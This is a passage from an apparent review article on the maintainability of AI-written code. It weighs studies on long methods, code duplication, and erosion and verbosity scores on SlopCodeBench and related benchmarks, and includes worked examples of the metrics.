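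This is good evidence that an agent can produce working software with very long methods, but Kashif and colleagues had no human-written applications for comparison, so it isn't evidence that people would write shorter ones. Of the 171 long methods, 123 were in the front end, the part of an application that users see. Programmers who use React, a front-end library in several of these projects, often write a whole screen as one function, including the page layout, so human-written front ends can have very long functions too. Cursor chose the underlying models automatically, so the results can't be attributed to any one model.

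#### The same board game, from students and models

*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) provides the best human baseline for a complete program. Postgraduate students on a software maintainability course had to write the board game Kalah in Java. The researchers took 93 submissions from 2021, before AI coding assistants were widely available, and 57 from 2024. They had three models write the same game, 90 times for each version of the prompt, with up to five attempts to repair a failing program. They kept only programs that passed all 19 tests, each of which plays a complete game.

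This comparison avoids two of the problems with contest code, because the students had been told to aim for a maintainable design and every program in it worked.

The models' programs generally had less code than the students' but concentrated it in fewer classes. The largest class held 31% of the code in the typical 2021 submission and 41% to 52% in the typical model program, even when the prompt asked for small classes and short methods. The table gives the median for each model, first without design advice and then with this detailed design advice. The last row counts eleven kinds of code smell that occur within methods.

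| Median per program | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4 → 6 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 4 |
| Lines of code | 214 → 301 | 205 → 245 | 108 → 159 |
| Share of code in the largest class | 52% → 43% | 50% → 41% | 100% → 52% |
| Method-level smells per 1,000 lines | 68 → 14 | 54 → 42 | 425 → 204 |

With no design advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically wrote the whole game as one class of about 108 lines. It wrote the shortest programs of the three models but did much the worst on smells within methods. The shortness of its programs doesn't explain its high rate of these smells per thousand lines. With detailed advice, the medians imply roughly 32 method-level smells in a typical Gemini 3.1 Pro program and 4 in a typical GPT-5.4 program, although the GPT-5.4 program is almost twice as long.

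The models wrote less code partly because they left out classes that most of the 2021 students wrote. In Kalah, players move seeds between small pits called houses and larger ones called stores. The researchers listed six things in the rules that should each have a class, including the board, a player, a house and a store. The typical 2021 submission had classes for five of them, while the typical model program had classes for two or three, even when the prompt gave detailed advice. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 never created a class for a house or a store. The code that handles them goes into the remaining classes instead and makes those classes larger.

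The study does not report method lengths separately, so it doesn't show whether the models or the students wrote longer methods. When given the detailed advice, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer method-level smells per thousand lines than either group of students, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had more.

The 2024 students fell between the 2021 students and the models on many measures. The largest class in their typical program held 40% of the code, and their code had more method-level smells than the 2021 students' code. Zhang and colleagues don't know which of the 2024 students used AI, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers will still find it increasingly hard to collect human code that no model has influenced.

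### Do more capable models write longer methods?

Zhu and colleagues argue that long methods are a side effect of a model's ability. In their account, a strong model tries to handle every unusual case and writes all the logic in one block, while a weak model stops too early to write anything long. They call this a trade-off between reasoning and complexity.

Their best evidence comes from two models in the same family, Qwen. The larger one wrote 11 long methods with the plain prompt and 13 with the structured one, and the smaller one wrote 7 with each. The other models don't fit a simple trend. With the plain prompt, Qwen Coder 30B wrote 7 long methods and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, although the researchers present Gemini as one of the stronger models. Llama 3 70B, which is larger than both DeepSeek Coder and the smaller Qwen, wrote none. The paper gives no pass rates, so its ranking of the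 models by ability is based on their size and reputation.

The second half of the argument is better supported: weak models look tidy because they write too little. In the Java study by Paul and colleagues, Falcon had the fewest smells of the four models, but only 47% of its programs passed the tests, against 68% to 74% for the others. Its working programs averaged 32.1 smells, about the same as those from ChatGPT and Gemini Pro, while its failed programs averaged 23.7, so its advantage came entirely from code that did not work. Llama's score of zero in the contest experiment may have a similar explanation, since Zhu and colleagues describe its failed solutions as concise but inadequate.

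The Kalah programs allow a fairer test, because they all worked and the researchers recorded how often each model succeeded at the first attempt. With the detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all the tests first time in 4 of 90 runs, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 83. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had almost five times as many method-level smells per thousand lines, which fits the idea that more capable models write more bloated methods. GPT-5.4 does not fit this pattern, because it passed first time in 50 of 90 runs but had only a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of method-level smells.

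## Do language models duplicate code instead of reusing it?

The evidence is mixed. In one busy open-source project, functions added by coding agents seemed to resemble existing code more than functions added by people did. A commercial dataset also shows duplication rising since 2023. But in a much broader comparison, human code had about twice as much copied text as AI code. The share of duplicated lines in 50 long-lived projects has also hardly changed since 2021.

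These results can all be true at once, because a model that fails to reuse a helper may write its own version with different code, and a tool that detects only copied text will miss it. The most direct test is to compare each new function with the functions the project already had.

### New functions in pull requests

Huang and colleagues came closest to that test. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. They took these from AIDev, a collection that includes many pull requests submitted by coding agents on their own. They kept only those from Python projects with more than 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, which left 3,858.

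Changes by agents and people differed little on ordinary measures of size and complexity. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines to a file, compared with 23.0 for people. About 85% of the changes to files had a complexity score of zero. Only 11 of roughly 22,300 changes reached the high-risk range, and people made six of those.

Agents removed fewer lines than people on average (16.6 against 25.5), but the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that agents tend to add new code without removing old code. The only significant difference in removals was in multi-line strings, which often hold documentation in Python.

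To measure reuse, Huang and colleagues devised the Max Redundancy Score. It takes a lot of computing, so they calculated it only for the 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents and the project with the most pull requests in AIDev. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every function in the project just before the pull request, and every function that the pull request adds.
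2. Drop any added function that is really an old one under a new name or in a new place. A tool called PyRef detects these.
3. Compute an embedding of each function with CodeSage-Large, a neural network trained on code.
4. Find the existing function most similar to each new one. The highest of these similarities is the pull request's score.

As a formula, for a pull request P with new functions f and a project with existing functions g,

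MRS(P) = max over f of [ max over g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

where v(f) is the embedding of f and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To calculate the cosine, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. If the embeddings were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products would add up to 24 and each arrow would have length 5, so the cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. Two arrows in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

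Suppose a pull request to the shop's program adds two functions. One, `invoice_total`, works out the discounted price of an order, which the existing helper `order_total` already does. The other, `format_date`, has nothing to do with prices. The similarities might be:

| New function | Similarity to `order_total` | Similarity to `order_report` | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice_total` | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
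| `format_date` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The pull request scores 0.85. Averaging the last column would give about 0.53, and each additional unrelated function would lower the average, even though the shop would still have two copies of its discount rule. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one bad duplicate is enough to cause trouble when the rule changes.

The agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average and the human ones 0.153, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The two groups were similar at low scores, but agents scored higher in the range from 0.3 to 0.8.

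### Does a higher score mean more duplication?

The agent average, a cosine similarity of 0.287, corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and the human average corresponds to about 81 degrees. On this scale, 0 degrees is a match and 90 degrees is no similarity, so the agent average doesn't mean that the typical agent pull request contains a clone.

Even functions with a high similarity score may not be interchangeable. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) describes two functions from jdaviz, an astronomy program, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both contain nearly the same short test for whether a viewer displays images. But one function reports whether all the selected viewers pass the test, while the other sets up a filter and then selects every viewer. A programmer could move the shared test into a helper, but could not replace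 either function with the other. This score came from a different neural network than the crewAI scores, so 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both, but the same problem can arise with any embedding.

Interpreting the crewAI scores requires reading the high-scoring pairs and counting the real clones. Huang and colleagues checked only ten results by hand, in case PyRef had missed moved or renamed functions. They do not report how many of the high-scoring pairs were duplicates.

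A more serious problem with the averages is that the paper does not explain how it scored pull requests that add no functions. Many pull requests only edit existing functions or change settings or documentation, and the formula is undefined for these because there are no new functions to compare.

If pull requests that add no function counted as zero, the whole gap between the human and agent averages could arise without any difference in duplication. Suppose that 30% of human pull requests and 60% of agent pull requests add a function, and that the average score among these is 0.5 in both groups. The overall averages would then be 0.15 for people and 0.30 for agents, almost exactly what Huang and colleagues found.

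The low human average of 0.153 makes this explanation plausible. It is supposed to measure similarity to the closest match in an entire project, and large projects usually contain something that looks a little like any new function. When Marchezan and colleagues compared functions with their 20 nearest neighbours, the median similarity was between 0.28 and 0.54, depending on the language, the period and the neural network. A large number of zeros would explain why the average for the closest match is even lower.

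The score also rises with the number of functions a pull request adds. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely matching an old one, a pull request with one new function would have a 10% chance of a high score, but one with five would have a 41% chance. Agents would then score higher simply by adding more functions per pull request. Comparing only pull requests that add the same number of functions would remove both problems.

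The study addresses the right question, whether new code repeats what the project already has, but its evidence is suggestive at best. It covers one project, and its score could differ between agents and people for reasons other than duplication.

### Do reviewers object?

A reviewer who knows the project well might catch a redundant function before it is merged. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the review comments on all 3,858 pull requests, excluding those by bots. They used a language model that scores text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality.

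Most comments on both agents' and people's pull requests were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Overall, reviewers were no more negative about the agents' code. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so redundant code builds up unnoticed.

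The comments are weak support for that conclusion. A reviewer can ask for the removal of a duplicate in a neutral tone, and people may see little point in getting angry with a program. The emotion model was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion. Most importantly, the study doesn't link the comments to the redundancy scores. If reviewers overlook duplication, their comments should be about the same on agent pull requests with and without a redundant function, but nobody has made that comparison with these data.

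### Copied text is more common in human code

A search for repeated text gives the opposite result. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for programmers' comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and had 19,816 files after filtering out irrelevant mentions.

A file with such a comment can still be mostly human work, so they worked out which function or file each comment referred to. For example, a comment just above a function normally describes that function, while one at the top of a file describes the whole file. They checked samples by hand and judged that 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were correctly identified.

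For comparison, they looked for human code in the same project and language, starting in the AI code's folder and working outwards. The human code had to predate the project's first known use of AI and, where possible, be within 20% of the AI code's length. This gave 7,471 AI files and 15,424 human ones. They ran jscpd, the token-based clone detector, on both sets.

| | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
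| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Lines duplicated across files | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Clones per file | 0.504 | 0.448 |

The human files had nearly twice the share of duplicated lines, and almost all of that duplication was across files. The AI files had slightly more clones each. Since the files were similar in length, the AI clones may have been shorter.

Part of the gap could come from how Mao and colleagues matched files. They chose up to two human files for each AI file, often from the same folder, and neighbouring files are more likely to share code. When they repeated the analysis with only one human file per AI file, the human code still had more duplication across files.

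That concern also suggests a bigger limitation, which is that the 14.3% may leave out AI code that duplicates code elsewhere in the project. Extra human files could raise the human figure only if jscpd compared the chosen human files with each other. If it treated the AI files the same way, it didn't compare them with the rest of the project. Suppose a programmer asks ChatGPT for a function that calculates discounts, and the project already has one in a file outside the sample. The new function would be redundant, but it wouldn't count towards the 14.3%.

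jscpd can also miss copies with renamed variables, and it can't find type-4 clones (same job, different text). If models mostly produce type-4 clones while people copy and paste, as Huang and colleagues suspect, a text search would find more duplication in human code and an embedding search would find more in AI code, which is what the two studies found. But this is still a guess. To test it, someone would have to count type-4 clones in both kinds of code and confirm them by hand.

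The sample may also be a poor guide to how today's agents write code. It consists of code that people chose to keep, perhaps edited, and labelled as AI-generated, and most of it came from ChatGPT. Programmers who paste code from a chat window have often shown the model little or none of the project, whereas an agent can search the whole project for an existing helper function before writing its own.

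#### What matching by size removes

Mao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI and human files in the number of source lines. This is not evidence about whether models write longer files or functions, because the researchers had chosen human files and functions of similar length. Most other structural differences were also very small, including those in complexity, which tends to rise with length.

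Matching by size can hide the effect of poor reuse. Suppose a model writes 60 lines for a job that a person would do in 20 by calling existing helpers. The study compares the model's function with some other human function of about 60 lines, which may do a harder job, so it doesn't count the 40 unnecessary lines.

Matching by size is still reasonable, because longer files have more room for clones. But the comparison then shows only whether AI code contains more copied text than human code of the same length.

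The duplication figures also combine all the programming languages in the sample, of which Python and JavaScript are the most common. When Mao and colleagues split their security results by language, they found more warnings per thousand lines in AI code than in human code for C, but fewer for Python. Duplication could differ between languages in a similar way, which the combined figures would not show.

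### Has duplication risen since AI arrived?

Another approach is to measure whether duplication has grown as AI tools have spread, regardless of who wrote each line. The best-known figures come from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear's latest analysis, conducted with the toolmaker GitKraken, which covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026.

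GitClear counts a passage as duplicated if at least five consecutive meaningful lines of it occur elsewhere. By this measure, duplication is 81% higher than before AI. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, warns of ending up with "five different implementations of the same thing", but he also sees signs that the rise is slowing.

The same analysis found a 70% fall in moved code, which LeadDev presents as a fall in reuse. Moving code and reusing it are related, but this fall mainly shows that programmers are reorganising less. A programmer who turns the long order report into the helper version moves one copy of the discount rule into `order_total` and deletes the others. Someone who later calls `order_total` from a new part of the program reuses that code without moving anything.

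A less prominent GitClear figure measures reuse more directly. New changes now contain 35% fewer calls to other functions, which GitClear tracks as "functional connectivity". In the order report example, the helper version calls `order_total` three times, and the long version never does. We would expect this kind of decline if models often rewrite helpers instead of calling them.

In GitClear's earlier figures, the size of the increase in duplication depends heavily on the measure. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a study of 211 million changed lines, in which copied code more than doubled, from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18%. In an article about the same study, LeadDev reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code.

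#### How much of the rise is due to AI?

These are trends across all code changes, so they can't show whether AI wrote any particular clone. About a quarter of the commits (saved sets of changes) in the 2026 analysis were AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and the other three-quarters still duplicated code at the old rate, the AI-assisted commits would have to duplicate code at about 4.2 times that rate to raise the average by 81% (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81).

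An increase that large is possible, especially if AI-assisted commits are bigger than average. But some of the other commits probably contain AI code too, because a programmer can paste it from a chat window without leaving a record. Programmers may also have changed how they work for other reasons, such as tighter deadlines or a shift towards new products. The data start in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the "pre-AI" baseline may already include some AI code.

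GitClear sells measurements of code quality, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. Another of its reports, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, offers to produce the same kinds of figures for readers' own teams. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but outsiders can't examine the anonymised private projects in its earlier dataset.

#### Fifty projects over five years

Marchezan and colleagues found much less change. They randomly selected 25 Java and 25 Python projects from 912 long-lived open-source projects that had begun to use coding agents. They used SonarQube to measure the percentage of duplicated lines in each project in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The table gives the medians.

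| Duplicated lines | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 6.4% | 6.25% | 6.35% |
| Python | 3.35% | 4.3% | 3.55% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. There were 7% fewer code smells per function in 2026 than in 2021, but the researchers caution that ordinary maintenance could explain this.

The results don't necessarily contradict GitClear's. GitClear measures the code programmers change, while this study measures all the code in a project, most of which is old. Suppose 10% of a project's code is new, and 12% of the new code is duplicated, compared with 6% of the old. The rate for the whole project would rise only from 6% to 6.6%, which would be hard to notice among 50 very different projects. SlopCodeBench avoids this dilution because its agents write the whole program.

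Each project had at least 1,000 commits, at least two main contributors and a system for automated building or testing. Teams like these may catch duplicates that would survive in a new project with one developer. All 50 projects had adopted agents, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

### Likeness between projects

Some researchers worry that AI will make all software alike. If thousands of programmers ask the same few models for help, their programs may end up with the same structure and libraries. This is separate from duplication within a project. If two shops each have their own copy of `order_total`, each shop still has only one place to change its discount. Similarity between projects may even help a programmer who moves from one to the other.

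Marchezan and colleagues measured similarity within projects, so their results bear on duplication but can't show whether different projects are becoming more alike, which is the worry their title refers to. They paired each function with similar ones from the same project and scored the pairs with two neural networks and a third measure that compares text and syntax. For 2024 and 2026, they included only functions that were new since the previous snapshot.

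The new Java functions in both later periods resembled each other less than the 2021 functions did, according to one of the neural networks and the text-and-syntax measure. Python functions showed no statistically significant change.

The fall in Java may be an artefact. The 2021 groups contained all the functions the projects had accumulated, an average of 20,000 each, while the later groups averaged about 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that a function is more likely to have a close match among 20,000 others than among 2,000. The later groups also left out older functions, so if an agent rewrote a helper from 2019, the two versions would not be compared.

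Comparing 2024 with 2026 is fairer because the groups were of similar size, and it covers the period in which these projects started using coding agents. In Java, similarity hardly changed between those years. In Python, new functions tended to become more alike in text and syntax, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). With only 25 projects in the sample, the increase could be real or due to chance.

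Two of the pairs that Marchezan and colleagues examined show that code duplication is older than the models. In the 2021 version of doccano, a text-labelling tool, one file has a function for deleting labels and another has almost the same function for deleting comments. In a Microsoft sample project from the agent period, the main code and the tests each have a nearly identical function that looks up a workspace's ID. The researchers could not determine why the project kept both.

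## Does code get worse as an agent keeps extending it?

Code usually gets worse as an agent keeps extending it, at least by SlopCodeBench's measures. In about three-quarters of its runs, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in a few complicated functions, and a larger share of the program's lines were cloned or wasteful. The agents' code also scored worse than code from human repositories, but those repositories contain very different kinds of programs. Newer models score much better, though differences between studies may explain part of the improvement.

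### A program built in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. A poor early design therefore stays in the program unless the agent rewrites it.

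The specifications describe only what a user would see, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions. It never sees the tests, which run the program from outside, so they can't reveal a good design. The agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one.

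One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many different strings.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Match the structure of code, using patterns with placeholders that can stand for any name or value.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code by their structure, and fix matches automatically.
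5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it keeps all language-specific code in one place, adding another language is easy. In one solution, by the fifth checkpoint, most of the branching was in one 117-line function, `find_matches_in_file`. The function checks which kind of rule it is handling, then checks again further down.

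The most striking example comes from a different problem, a command-line program that manages records such as blueprints and their revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 started with a `main` function of 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13. It read the user's options with argparse, a module in Python's standard library. By the eighth checkpoint, `main` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had dropped argparse and written its own loop, with two branches for each of seven options. In simplified form, the branches for one option look like this:

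```python
if word == "--role":                # as in: --role admin
    role = words[i + 1]
    i = i + 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):    # as in: --role=admin
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i = i + 1
```

The other six options repeat this code with different names. One helper could have replaced all fourteen branches, and argparse had already made them unnecessary. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports benchmark results in which agents write better code but reimplement existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions.

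### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues track two measures. The first, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity is in its most complex functions. Each function f has a "mass" that combines its cyclomatic complexity, CC, with its length:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

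Because of the square root, a function's mass depends more on its complexity than on its length. Doubling the complexity doubles the mass, but the length has to quadruple to do the same.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 21 and nine 9-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 21 × √100 = 210. Each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, for a total of 81. Erosion is 210/291, or 0.72.

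A complexity of 21 means 20 decision points. If a programmer splits the large function into four, with five decision points each, every part has a complexity of 6 and erosion drops to 0, although the program still makes all 20 decisions. If the programmer instead splits it into two functions of 50 lines with a complexity of 11 each, erosion is still 0.66. Moving one decision point out of each half would bring erosion to 0. Small changes near the threshold of 10 can therefore have a large effect on the score.

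Erosion also doesn't measure method length. A 300-line function with no branches has a complexity of 1, so it never counts as eroded. Both versions of the order report score 0, because even the long one has a complexity of only 7.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) found that agents can lower erosion mainly by splitting functions. They ran four newer models on 35 of the problems and, after each change to the code, told the agent which of its changed functions had a complexity above 6. Final erosion fell almost to zero. To see how much of this came from splitting, they merged each eligible helper that had only one caller back into that caller, both in the finished programs and in those from a control group that had received general advice but no measurements. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion between the two groups remained.

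Splitting can still be worthwhile. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions by two of the models and judged that 17 divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. But the erosion score can't distinguish a useful division from an arbitrary one.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are clones or that break one of 137 rules against wasteful code:

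verbosity = (lines that are cloned, flagged or both) / (all lines)

The rules cover patterns such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both cloned and flagged counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 cloned lines and 40 flagged ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40, even though only 25% of its lines are cloned.

### How much the code declined

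Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, telling each one only to satisfy the specification and keep track of the libraries it needed. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. Some of that growth comes from the programs getting larger, so erosion is better evidence that the code got worse, because it is measured as a share of the whole program.

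The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication. The share of cloned lines in the code grew by 96%, while the rate of rule violations, which flag wasteful code, grew by only 0.3%. *agent copy pasta*, a blog post on an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, similarly reports that agents failed to refactor when an extension called for it.

Most of the erosion, however, was already in the agents' first versions of the programs. Repeated editing increased erosion by about 0.026 per checkpoint, or roughly 0.12 over a problem of typical length. Erosion averaged 0.68 across all checkpoints, so the first versions must have averaged about 0.6.

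### Are human repositories a fair comparison?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each to see how the code had changed.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |
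| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of repositories |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The agents' code had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the verbosity of the human code. The human figures varied little with popularity. Average erosion was 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. Human code often gets more verbose too, almost as often as the agents' code, but by much less at each step.

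The growth rates are hard to compare because they are measured over very different steps. An agent's step is a new checkpoint, which can mean rewriting much of a small program. A repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, and old code dilutes the effect of new code, as in the fifty projects that Marchezan and colleagues measured.

Chapados and colleagues also ran their four models on *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark in which agents update published Python projects to the next release. The projects' original code had an average erosion of 0.33, almost the same as in the 473 repositories. Even when the agents got no advice on quality, their updates raised erosion by only about 0.001 or less. The fivefold difference in the growth of erosion may therefore be due as much to the programs' size as to who wrote them.

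The difference in levels is harder to dismiss, but it has similar problems. A small command-line program needs many branches to read options and choose between commands, while such code is only a small part of a large library. The rules behind the verbosity score also favour human programmers, because Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful patterns they had seen in agents' code. Wasteful patterns more typical of people may not be covered by any rule.

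People also duplicate some code deliberately, as with the useful clones that Kapser and Godfrey catalogued. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, without knowing what came next. Zhang and colleagues had a human baseline for their board game, but their students wrote the game only once. SlopCodeBench has no such baseline, so although its results show that agents' new programs are more eroded than established human projects, they don't show that people would have done better on the same tasks.

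Orlanski and colleagues also looked for signs of AI use in the repositories. Among 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% had more erosion afterwards, but the median rise was only 0.014, small enough that ordinary growth could explain it.

### Does it help to ask for better code?

The human comparison also depends on the agents' instructions. The standard prompt told them they only needed to satisfy the specification, which gave them no reason to plan for later changes. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three of OpenAI's models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid functions that do too much, heavy nesting and needless variables. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

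| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Passed core tests | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
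| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository, and GPT 5.5's verbosity was close to the human level. The twofold gap in erosion therefore describes agents that have not been asked for maintainable code, rather than agents in general.

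The prompts mostly improved the initial code but didn't stop it from getting worse. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it began with. Advice may work better when the agent gets it more often. Chapados and colleagues repeated general advice after every measurable change to the code, without giving the agent any measurements, and this alone lowered final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model.

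The prompts that improved code structure also seemed to reduce correctness. The share of checkpoints solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with plan-first. Both prompts also made the agents about 12% more expensive to run.

The loss in correctness is uncertain. GPT 5.5 had the largest drops, from 29 solved checkpoints to 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. But each figure comes from a single run, and an early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint, so a few unlucky errors could explain much of the difference. With plan-first, all three models did slightly better on the core tests, which cover only behaviour that the specification mentions or shows. If the loss is real, it may come from less obvious cases.

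### Scores for newer models

The strongest of the original 15 models are now several generations old. In October 2026, Kadam published erosion scores for 13 newer or open-weight models in the review cited earlier. The table compares some of them with their predecessors.

| Model family | Orlanski and colleagues | Kadam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.76 (4.7) | 0.33 (5.5) |
| GPT | 0.49 (5.5) | 0.36 (6.1 Sol) |
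| GLM | 0.71 (5.1) | 0.38 (5.3) |
| Kimi | 0.76 (K2.6) | 0.41 (K3) |
| MiniMax | 0.73 (M2.7) | 0.45 (M3) |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.35. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, the best models now write code with about as much erosion as the average human repository, even on small new programs.

More capable models also had lower erosion. Across the 13 models, erosion correlated at −0.97 with success on DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks in real repositories. Three much weaker models account for some of that correlation, but it is still about −0.90 among the other ten. This pattern doesn't fit Zhu and colleagues' idea that long methods are a side effect of ability. The original results were less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate on core tests, 67.3%, but also one of the highest erosion scores, 0.75.

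Some of the improvement may come from differences in how the two studies ran the benchmark. One of the weakest models Kadam tested, gpt-oss-120b, has training data ending in June 2024 and solved only 18% of the DeepSWE tasks. Yet its erosion score of 0.57 was better than those of 13 of the 15 models in the original study. Such a weak model is unlikely to write better-structured code than Claude Opus 4.7. Its score may be better because it stopped early on some problems, before its programs had time to erode.

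Scores for the same model also vary between studies. Kadam gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 0.42, while Chapados and colleagues' figures imply about 0.63 for it with no feedback. Chapados and colleagues measured erosion at the last checkpoint, left out test code and used a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Their figures also imply about 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna, higher than the average for any of the original 15 models, so new models don't always score well. They advise against ranking models by these levels, because they didn't run all the models under the same conditions.

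Kadam reports one erosion score per model and no verbosity scores. The erosion scores show that newer models write less eroded programs overall, but not whether the code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

The erosion measure can also disagree with other measures of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared how agents change programs with two different architectures, and found that erosion went in the opposite direction from its main structural results.

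### Following correctness over time

Two other benchmarks follow a program through many changes but score only whether it works. *SWE-CI* (2026) uses the histories of public repositories and treats maintainability as the ability to keep changing a program without breaking it. Its EvoScore is a weighted average of correctness after each of N rounds of changes:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaɴ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

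Here a₁ is the correctness score after the first round, a₂ the score after the second, and so on. The weight γ is at least 1, and higher values make later rounds count for more.

Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three rounds, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 1, both get 0.60. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first gets 0.47 and the second 0.64. A γ above 1 therefore favors an agent that starts slowly but builds code it can keep extending.

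EvoClaw, now called *SWE-Milestone* (2026), has agents add a series of features to an existing project. According to *MemTrace* (2026), it has 98 graded milestones in five languages, taken from seven projects that include the search tool ripgrep and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The benchmark scores new features separately from damage to old ones. If an agent delivers nine of ten required changes but breaks three tests that used to pass, it scores high on completeness without resolving the milestone.

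*Agentic Software* (2026) reports that success rates fall from more than 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when each change builds on the agent's earlier ones. Bad structure is only one possible cause of this drop. A bug in an early feature can break every later feature that depends on it, even in a well-organised program. Both benchmarks also start from code that people wrote, so the agent inherits a design instead of choosing one.

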